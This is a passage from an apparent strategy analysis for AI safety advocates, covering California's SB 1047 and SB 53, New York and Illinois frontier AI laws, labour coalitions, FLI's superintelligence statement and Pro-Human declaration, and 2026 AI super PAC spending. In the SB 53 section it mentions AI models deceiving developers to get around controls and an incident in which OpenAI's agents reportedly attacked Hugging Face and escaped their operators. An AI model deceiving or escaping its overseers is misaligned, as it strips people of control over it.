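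Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He agreed in a message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in a later California Legislature analysis). But he objected that the bill set strict standards for large models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Several prominent members of his own party had asked for the veto, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Two years later, Khanna was calling for international safety standards.

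The unions' support came too late to change many votes in the legislature, and by then SB 1047 needed only Newsom's approval. SAG-AFTRA did have influence with him. That September, he went to its headquarters to sign two bills it had supported on AI in entertainment. He also signed AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. A joint letter published by NAVA (2024), the National Association of Voice Actors, had asked him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047. Because the bills were separate, he could sign the one on training data for the artists and give safety advocates a working group in place of SB 1047.

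### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener started again in 2025 with the two least controversial parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the new bill, SB 53, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. All ten Republican senators voted for it, according to the roll call in the final analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

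That vote is weaker evidence of Republican support than it looks, because Wiener did not add rules on safety plans and incident reports until July, after Newsom's working group had recommended more transparency (Encode, 2025). The Assembly passed the final text by 45 to 7 in September, but the analysis does not name those who voted. Economic Security Project (2025), a group affiliated with one of the sponsors, claims bipartisan support for SB 53, but the clearest evidence concerns a version without the law's main requirements. An advocate who told a Republican in another state that California's Republican senators unanimously backed the law would be overstating the evidence.

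SB 53 had wider support than SB 1047 had in its first months. Its 48 listed supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, the Iron Workers, the state Democratic Party, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. SAG-AFTRA and the UFCW are not on the list. The bill offered labour three of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute, which was a specific benefit but not a large one.

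The Iron Workers, a building trades union, supported both bills. The analyses don't give the union's reasons, but neither bill stopped anyone from building data centres, so a construction union could support rules on AI models without its members losing work.

On 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted, legislators put a much narrower version into print. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

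- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- raised the revenue at which the full rules apply from $100 million to $500 million
- let developers keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public reports, though the state still gets a confidential summary
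- limited some of the incidents that companies must report to those that cause actual harm.

The last change could matter most. Under the final text, a developer must report the theft of a model or a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so unless the deception clause applied, California might have had no right to a report on the best-known case of AI escaping its operators.

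Still, the law is useful to people worried about loss of control. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. It must follow the plan or face a fine. The definition of catastrophic risk still includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, although the Chamber of Progress objected that this was too abstract. But the developer writes the plan itself and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

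Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In 2024, Wiener had complained that the governor's criticisms came too late to change that year's bill. This time, the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, Encode told CalMatters in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The main trade groups were still listed as opponents, so the cuts seem to have won over Newsom more than the industry, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

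### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, written by Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text much closer to California's SB 53.

Illinois copied the same model and moved quickly. Legislators announced the text of SB 315 on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed it eight days later by 52 to 5, CNHI reports. The House followed on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists a Republican senator, Susan Rezin, among the bill's sponsors.

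These votes are much better evidence of Republican support than California's 37 to 0, because the bill had its main requirements in place when legislators voted. Illinois Democrats hold 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so even if all of them voted yes, at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators must have done so too. Only a few months earlier, the White House had helped stop a similar Republican bill in Utah.

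Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor has to check that the company complies with the law, which would probably catch a developer that ignores its own safety plan. But a company could write a poor plan, follow it and pass the audit.

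The law also stops local governments in Illinois from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 blocks only local rules on the most advanced models. A Chicago union that wanted a city ordinance on AI at work would have reason to check whether the Illinois clause prevents it. The final vote came two weeks after the bill was announced, which left very little time for a union federation to consult its members.

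### The law California's unions wanted

In 2025, the California Federation of Labor Unions campaigned for SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", introduced by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. The bill would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to make decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire anyone, and required a person to review decisions made mainly by the system.

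The bill passed the Senate by 28 to 9 and the Assembly by 45 to 17, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Republicans held 10 Senate seats and 20 Assembly seats, so these were probably close to party-line votes. Groups such as the retailers' and grocers' associations also opposed SB 7, whose rules on automated management directly affect businesses like supermarkets. They had no reason to fight SB 53, a safety bill that covers a handful of AI companies.

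Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025) notes that legislators had already weakened the bill. The governor said it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools. He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025).

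The unions came back in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a person corroborate the decision with other evidence or with the information behind the system's output. Without that corroboration, the employer can't use the output. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the law leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and requires notice only after the employer has used the system.

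Newsom signed both SB 947 and SB 53 a year after vetoing a broader version of each. But the unions kept more of what they had wanted than SB 1047's supporters did. SB 947 still stops a machine from firing someone on its own, whereas SB 53 dropped SB 1047's power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Narrowing the bill may not have been the only reason it succeeded. Newsom signed it weeks before the midterm elections, on his last day to sign or veto bills before leaving office. He used the occasion to attack Donald Trump for failing to regulate AI, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports.

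Two of the other laws he signed that day could help safety advocates indirectly. SB 951 requires employers to state in mass-layoff notices when automation is wholly or substantially the cause, and which jobs it is replacing. The state will publish summaries, so Californians will have some of the figures that Warner and Hawley want to collect nationally. AB 1979 stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. That should help preserve human skills.

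### Did they support each other's bills?

Unions clearly supported the safety bills, but it is less clear that safety groups supported the unions' bills. Law360's account of SB 7 names Lorena Gonzalez of the Labor Federation as a supporter and business groups as opponents, and does not mention an AI safety group. Some safety groups may have sent letters that went unreported, but letters that drew so little attention would not have helped the unions much with Newsom.

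Safety groups had a defensible reason not to campaign for SB 7. Doing so would have angered retailers and small businesses that did not object to SB 53, and it might have lost Republican votes. MIRI makes this argument about extra demands, and the votes on SB 7 give it some support. But a union may feel used if it lends its name to a safety bill and hears nothing when its own bill is in trouble. FLI signed a labour letter to Congress in 2026, which suggests that at least one large safety group was willing to help more openly by then.

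In California in 2025, an AI safety law passed while a bill backed by its supporters' allies failed. The reverse happened in 2024, when actors and artists got their laws and the safety bill SB 1047 failed. Separate bills avoid the trade that Leicht fears, but they let a governor choose which allies to satisfy. California's governor did so in both years without the agreement of anyone in the coalition.

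### What the companies' support cost

AI companies became more supportive as the bills became milder, though this is not the whole explanation:

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
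| Anthropic | Mildly favourable, no endorsement | No endorsement | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No endorsement | No endorsement | Endorsed |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on the Monday after the cuts appeared in print, becoming the first large AI company to do so, KQED reported. The timing does not show that Anthropic asked for the cuts. If opponents claimed that the bill would ruin the industry, a legislator could now point to a leading company that wanted it.

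The sponsors also reassured legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. Requirements this light make a law easier to pass but do little to change what companies do. The law mainly makes it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, or for a careless competitor to make none. The $1 million fine adds only a little pressure, since it is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the full rules and a far smaller share for OpenAI and Anthropic.

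In 2025, OpenAI argued for national rules instead of separate state laws. In Illinois, it first backed a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm, then endorsed SB 315. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI says that its blanket support for the earlier bill was an oversight and that it never supported the liability shield.

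The companies had a practical reason to accept SB 315, which let them follow much the same rules in three states. CNHI reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have now more or less created one. The danger is that companies will treat this standard as a maximum. They could oppose a stronger bill in a fourth state as inconsistent with the existing laws, or ask Congress to adopt the weak standard and preempt stricter state laws.

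Yet Illinois shows that a state can still improve on the standard. To calm the opposition, California dropped a requirement for audits from 2030. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill that requires audits from 2028. California's advocates may have given up the audits too easily. The companies may also have become willing to accept audits only after California's law showed that they could operate under regulation.

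### When to bring unions in, and what to trade

An advocate should approach unions while she is still drafting the bill. SAG-AFTRA's letter in September 2024 was sincere and well argued, but the union had not helped write the bill it supported or spent months asking legislators to pass it. If she approaches a union in the autumn before a legislative session, it can still ask for a clause that fits the bill. Whistleblower protection for contractors is a good candidate, because unions know how employers use contract work to avoid obligations, and some of the people who test AI models are contractors.

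She also needs support from the governor's staff at that stage. SB 1047 and SB 7 both passed with comfortable majorities, but the governor vetoed them. A union can help if it has endorsed the governor or expects to deal with him for years, which is true of few AI safety groups.

The fairest trade is for the advocate's engineers to testify for the union's bill and for the union's members to come to the hearing on hers. Before the governor's office decides on either bill, the advocate and the union should each tell it that they want both signed. The voice actors' letter shows that asking doesn't guarantee this, but it is harder for a governor to sign only one of the bills when every member of the coalition has said they will object.

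If an opponent demands concessions, the bill's sponsor can first offer a later starting date. Illinois got audits partly by giving companies until 2028 to prepare. A higher revenue threshold is often acceptable too, provided the law still covers every company training the most advanced models. The sponsor should give up the fine before the audits, since auditors can reveal problems that a $1 million fine would not have prevented. She should fight hardest over the definition of an incident, because it determines whether the government hears about near misses or only disasters.

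Late amendments can weaken a bill even when no ally withdraws support. On 7 August 2025, Encode sent legislators a coalition letter supporting the 17 July version of SB 53 (Encode, 2025). Within a month, amendments had removed the bill's audits and its protection for contractors. The Labor Federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers were still listed as supporters four days after the cuts. With the final votes days away, the unions could accept the weaker text or help to defeat it.

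If unions or civil society groups resent losing a clause, it will show when someone asks them to support the next bill. An advocate can reduce that risk by agreeing with each ally in spring which clause it can't do without, and by calling them before a change is printed. If she has to drop a union's clause, she should tell the union herself and offer to work on a separate bill to restore it the following year.

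## Bringing left, right, churches and unions into one declaration

A statement of principles is easier to agree on than a state law, because signatories don't have to decide who enforces it, how large the fines are or whose clauses to cut before a vote. FLI has used such statements to build the broadest coalition that AI safety advocates have had so far. It published a one-sentence statement in October 2025 and a longer declaration in March 2026, and in September 2026 it brought Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon together on stage.

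### One sentence on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. Its wide range of signatories includes both people named in the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

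Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists many of the other signatories. They include Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The press release names no unions or union leaders.

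The statement had 32,214 signatures when thezvi wrote about its launch in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The total later passed 71,000, including about 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The sentence doesn't define superintelligence. FLI's introduction to it describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". A company could build AI that meets the second definition long before it builds one that meets the first. Signatories could ignore the difference, but anyone who turns the sentence into a bill has to choose a definition, and Sanders and Casar had to rewrite theirs before they introduced their bill. Signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

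FLI published a poll alongside the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, so his figure probably includes people who had no opinion. A 64 per cent majority is a good result, and an advocate who quotes the 95 per cent to a legislator makes it easy for a sceptical staffer to discredit her.

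### Can people support a ban before anyone has designed it?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, thought the statement was silly and counterproductive. According to thezvi, he argued that a prohibition would need a global authority to stop everyone from building superintelligence, that an authority that powerful would itself be dangerous, and that without one somebody would build superintelligence as soon as they could. He thought the signatories had endorsed a pleasant sentence, and that any real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign".

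Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. That description is hard to reconcile with his own view that human-level AI is not coming soon, because if he is right, a ban on superintelligence would stop almost nothing for years.

Tegmark replied to Ball that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball responded that child labour laws are much easier to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended vague statements, arguing that they let people find out how many others agree and that someone can write the plan afterwards.

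He has a point, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but a developer may not know in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. Still, Tegmark is right to put the call for a ban before the enforcement plan, since few legislators will work on enforcing a ban that nobody has asked for. Tens of thousands of people have now asked for one, and a workable plan for inspections would add more than another general statement.

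Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had told people never to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition because he couldn't see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed FLI added the condition to win over people like Ball. thezvi doubts Ball would really have kept quiet. Still, it is a good idea to ask opponents what they want before conceding anything to them.

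### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

FLI then invited about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's page gives 26 to 28 January.

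The secrecy probably helped. If the guest list had leaked, a conservative academic would have had to explain the progressives' presence to his supporters before there was any agreement to show them. FLI had also prepared by holding a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan, and Tegmark had been talking for months to Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), who had helped with the drafting but couldn't come to New Orleans.

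The meeting page for the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists about 100 people, though some may not have attended. They include people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, MIRI, PauseAI US and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Three are mothers who campaign for children's safety online. A dozen work for FLI, including a faith liaison and a labour organiser, so FLI had staff whose job was to build relationships with religious groups and unions. But the page lists only one person from a labour organisation, a policy manager at the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.

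FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. More than 100 technology figures had met at its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, to discuss principles for AI research, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the resulting principles. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. Leaving them out let other people speak, but it also meant that no developer was there to point out if a principle would be unworkable.

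Richardson's *Keep the Future Human* describes the discussions for the G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of religious organisations. FLI's Anthony Aguirre opened by asking for a declaration by the end of the meeting. Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, how it would affect human dignity, and whether people would keep their freedom and privacy. They saw religious communities as essential partners because people trust them, but many of these communities feel unprepared to discuss AI. The participants advised listening to these communities' worries, especially about young people and jobs.

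FLI wrote the preamble. Hardin (2026) says in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition drafted the declaration over several workshops before meeting in New Orleans to ratify it.

### What does 94 per cent approval show?

According to Nguyen, 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved even the least popular principle in the declaration. If all 90 attendees voted, only about five people objected to it. She doesn't report which principle it was, or whether the group had already dropped less popular ones. If it had, the high minimum would mean very little, because a group that drops every principle below 90 per cent will always have a minimum of at least 90.

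The guests were also far from a random sample. They had accepted an invitation from an organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, and somebody who thinks AI is going well had little reason to fly to New Orleans. This had a large effect on the vote. The prohibition on superintelligence, like every other principle, got at least 94 per cent, but only 69 per cent of voters supported it in FLI's own poll a few weeks later. FLI's staff made little difference to the result, because even if a dozen of them voted and all said yes, approval among everyone else was still about 94 per cent.

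The figure shows that people from the left and right who already distrust AI companies can agree on a text, which was not guaranteed. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly they agreed. The figure doesn't measure what Americans in general think.

### What the declaration contains

The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles, although Dawn reported 34, probably because the draft on the meeting page prints the principle about honest descriptions of AI systems twice.

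| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches, no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies, no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI, a right to delete personal data |
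| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Developer liability, criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

The principle on superintelligence repeats the 2025 statement almost word for word. Another principle, which could affect companies sooner, rules out designing AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", with no exception for when scientists agree that this is safe. The leading companies are trying to automate AI research, so read strictly, it would forbid one of their main projects. Safety advocates did well to get this into a document that parents and pastors also had to accept.

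The declaration's omissions probably made agreement easier. Its principles don't mention China, preemption, racial bias or data centres, and data centres would have divided the unions. They also include nothing specific about layoffs or collective bargaining, which is odd for a document framed as an answer to companies that want to replace people.

In the text approved in New Orleans, which the Future of Life Institute also published separately, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. They need this flexibility. If 94 per cent of people backed each of 33 principles and their objections were unrelated, only about 13 per cent would back all of them. The true share would be higher, because the same few people probably objected several times and most principles must have had more support than the least popular one. But a union's board could easily have objected to one of the 33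 principles, and this wording let it sign anyway.

The drawback is that a signature doesn't commit anyone to a particular principle. The Project Liberty Institute, for instance, signed with a note that the parts on liability and competition needed more work.

### Which unions and churches signed?

Two national unions signed as organisations, the AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. SAG-AFTRA had supported California's SB 1047 only after the legislature passed it, so this time the Future of Life Institute (FLI) contacted the union much earlier. No building trades union appears on the list of signatories in FLI's *New Poll* (2026), although the declaration would not block data centre construction.

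FLI first told journalists, wrongly, that the AFL-CIO had signed, and The Verge had to correct its story. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, which attached its own statement. In it, the institute supports the spirit of the principles and all five themes, calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and restates the AFL-CIO's own principles, but never mentions superintelligence. An advocate who tells a senator that the AFL-CIO wants superintelligence banned would be wrong about both which organisation signed and what it supported.

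The AFT's signature is stronger evidence, because the union signed a text containing a prohibition and FLI published no reservations from it. But six months later the AFT was not among the publicised endorsers of Sanders and Casar's ban. This was not inconsistent, because the AFT had agreed to a principle and the bill goes further than the declaration. Anyone who wants the union's support for a bill has to ask for it separately.

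The religious signatories are mostly networks and leaders, such as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual. No large denomination signed, and neither did the Latter-day Saints' church, although its head of AI governance was listed on the meeting page. Saying that "churches have signed" could therefore mislead, because a pastor may feel less free to preach about AI if their denomination hasn't taken a position.

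The text protects "faith communities" and religious practice and opposes legal personhood for AI, all of which religious people are likely to care about. Under the principle on personhood, companies also should not design AI that would deserve to be a legal person. People who believe that only God can make a person can agree with that, as can people who worry that a computer might one day suffer.

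Child-safety groups are better represented. They include Parents RISE!, the Heat Initiative and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, whose president, Megan Garcia, lost her son to suicide after he used a chatbot. The cooperation with FLI has also had a practical result. Five days after publishing the declaration, FLI announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures could help families but don't address superintelligence.

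The total on FLI's page had reached 908 people and 313 organisations. The number of organisations is less impressive than it sounds, because the published list names several twice and includes a photographer and a travel agent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, has signed, although FLI kept the industry out of the drafting. Microsoft had set up a team under him in 2025 to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Either he interprets the declaration's conditions loosely, or "the spirit" of the declaration allows for a wide range of positions.

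### A favourable poll and $8 million of advertising

FLI tested the principles in an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points (full questions in Future of Life Institute, *AI Principles*, 2026). For the headline result, respondents chose between two paragraphs. One began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and went on to human control, privacy and protection for children. The other began "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems" and argued for light rules and narrow liability. Overall, 80 per cent chose the first and 10 per cent the second. The first was the choice of 89 per cent of Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters.

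Few people would choose the second paragraph. It also leaves out the argument Republican leaders use most, that China will win if America slows down, which a pollster working for the industry would have put first.

The poll's question on superintelligence used the declaration's wording, but with "strong public support" in place of "strong public buy-in". Forty-five per cent of respondents strongly agreed with the prohibition, 24 per cent somewhat agreed, 24 per cent were not sure and 9 per cent disagreed. Respondents had already read six pairs of paragraphs about the need to control AI, which may have increased agreement. The questionnaire didn't explain what superintelligence was. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that far fewer people would support the prohibition if they could choose mandatory safety standards instead.

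Off-switches were more popular, with 83 per cent agreeing that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, including 69 per cent who agreed strongly. This is the safest line for a legislator to use in a speech.

FLI also ran an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", which started in February with a budget of up to $8 million, more than a sixth of what FLI spent in 2025. The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which FLI said it chose because AI was already affecting their economies. All five states were also electing a senator that year, though FLI's charitable status bars it from endorsing candidates.

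### Where Sanders and Bannon parted

On 15 September 2026, FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people came, including religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, the speakers announced beforehand included Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped to defeat the moratorium on state laws; Greg Casar; Walter Kim; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic over safety fears.

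Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control and said the public had "virtually no input" into a technology that is changing the world. Bannon, who followed him, said people did not trust the heads of AI companies, despite their money and power. He rejected the label "doomers" but said his side would not give these executives "carte blanche". So both men agreed that a few executives should not make these decisions alone.

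Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. Bannon wanted to stop sharing chips, technology and knowledge with China, and to take "all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China".

Sanders's treaty and Bannon's chip controls could coexist, as the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. But expelling researchers would make Chinese negotiators less willing to accept inspections, and it would treat people as suspects because of their nationality. It would also send skilled people to Chinese laboratories, speeding up the competitor Bannon fears. The declaration avoids this disagreement by not saying who should prohibit superintelligence, or where.

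At the time of the Assembly, Garcia told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for "a bad AI law". Her statement bears on Leicht's warning that a coalition will trade away the limits on dangerous AI. She is only one campaigner, and she was speaking before anyone had made an offer. But parents are the allies whom companies would most like to satisfy separately, so it is useful to have one of the best-known parents on record against such a deal.

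### A cross-party group that lasted a month

Humans First tried to go beyond a shared document by uniting left and right in one organisation. Alex McCoy was responsible for left-wing coalitions, and Amy Kremer, who helped organise the Trump rally of 6 January 2021, was responsible for conservative ones. In March 2026 the group gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall. One of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group.

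A month later, the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the original idea was great in theory, but that the left and the right work differently, down to the words they use (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have powerful models examined and approved before release. Few of them seem likely to have signed a letter from a group half run by climate activists.

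This suggests that rivals can sign one text and share a stage for a day, but should recruit separately. That way, each signatory can explain the declaration in their own side's language, without having to agree on every leaflet as members of a joint organisation do.

### Objections from the left, the industry and AI safety

Some Trump supporters call Humans First "astroturf", a rich donor's campaign made to look as if it comes from ordinary people. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz finances. Kremer answers that the group had become independent before she joined and that she has taken no money from Moskovitz. Her answer addresses her own motives better than the group's origins. FLI has the same problem because nearly all its money comes from one source, and it should expect any conservative it invites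 to ask about this.

David Sacks, then a leading White House official on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House also say that FLI's "doomerism" will slow innovation and help China. The censorship charge doesn't fit the declaration well, because one of its principles protects freedom of speech. The criticism about China is stronger, since the coalition hasn't agreed on an answer and its two most famous speakers gave opposite ones.

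Socialists have their own reasons to object. Appearing with Bannon makes him look more respectable, and his version of a pro-human policy would expel workers because of their nationality. The declaration also criticises monopolies partly because they "stifle innovation" and "imperil entrepreneurship", a complaint a business owner would make. It does not mention strikes or public ownership, and a coalition that needs conservative signatures cannot easily add them.

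Weingarten replies that this is a strategic alliance between political opponents. She told Nguyen that the AFT alone can put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers will get nervous if other unions, churches and some conservatives join it. Javorsky kept hearing a similar argument in New Orleans, that if people get AI wrong they won't have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues". That argument is persuasive to someone who expects a catastrophe, but a socialist who doesn't expect one could reasonably refuse to help Bannon's reputation in return for rules on chatbots.

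The coalition also has conflicts that the principles don't show. The declaration promises both child protection and data privacy. A Florida bill that Humans First supported would have required a parent's consent for children to have accounts with AI companions. Spitfire News reports that the bill's opponents include people who object to age verification and digital identity documents, because a company can't tell who is a child without checking everyone. A parent and a privacy campaigner could both sign the declaration and still take opposite sides on a bill like this.

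People in AI safety mainly worry that open letters can backfire. thezvi regrets welcoming FLI's 2023 letter, because opponents have used it ever since to claim that anyone worried about AI wanted to pause everything. He signed the 2025 statement because it doesn't seek to restrict ordinary AI. Nate Soares of MIRI also signed, though he would have worded it differently.

The declaration is harder to reconcile with MIRI's advice to leave other issues out, but MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed it. So did ControlAI, which otherwise talks only about extinction. They may have decided that a broad text does little harm when somebody else organises it, and that they can keep their own campaigns narrow.

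### Two groups on a march in London

The London march of 28 February 2026, held between the New Orleans meeting and the declaration's publication, brought together campaigners who are often suspicious of each other. PauseAI worries mostly about future catastrophe, while Pull the Plug worries mostly about harm that AI is doing now. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress calls the tension between these two camps "counterproductive for both sides" in his entry on the New Orleans meeting page. The march drew roughly as many people as the Assembly in Washington.

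FLI's coalition looked for principles that almost nobody would reject. The London groups made a few specific demands, including a global pause on frontier research and binding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public would make decisions about AI. These demands are firmer than "the spirit" of 33 principles, but two partners can agree on specifics much more easily than 313 can, and neither of the two had to persuade a conservative or a construction union.

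Citizens' assemblies could also measure public support, which FLI's text makes a condition for superintelligence without specifying how to measure it. An assembly that heard from experts for several weekends would be a better test than an online poll. But if its decisions were binding, it could also vote against a pause, and PauseAI would then have to choose between its demands for a pause and for citizens' assemblies.

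## Taking part in elections without tying the issue to one party

People can sign the same declaration and still vote for different candidates. A group that spends money on an election has to choose between them, and in a general election that usually means helping one party beat the other. AI safety advocates first did this on a large scale in the November 2026 midterms, when Americans elected the whole House and about a third of the Senate.

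### Two networks with an arm in each party

The industry's side organised first, when technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025. This network of super PACs wants light regulation and a single set of national rules for AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a very large fund, helped friendly candidates in both parties and campaigned against those who wanted tighter rules.

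A few months later, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules.

Each network has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future's are Think Big and American Mission, and Public First's are Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. AI does not appear in any of these names or in one of the first advertisements, which praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, for "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won, but a voter who chose him because of that advertisement had not expressed an opinion about AI.

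A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives the results for Congress:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races still uncalled |

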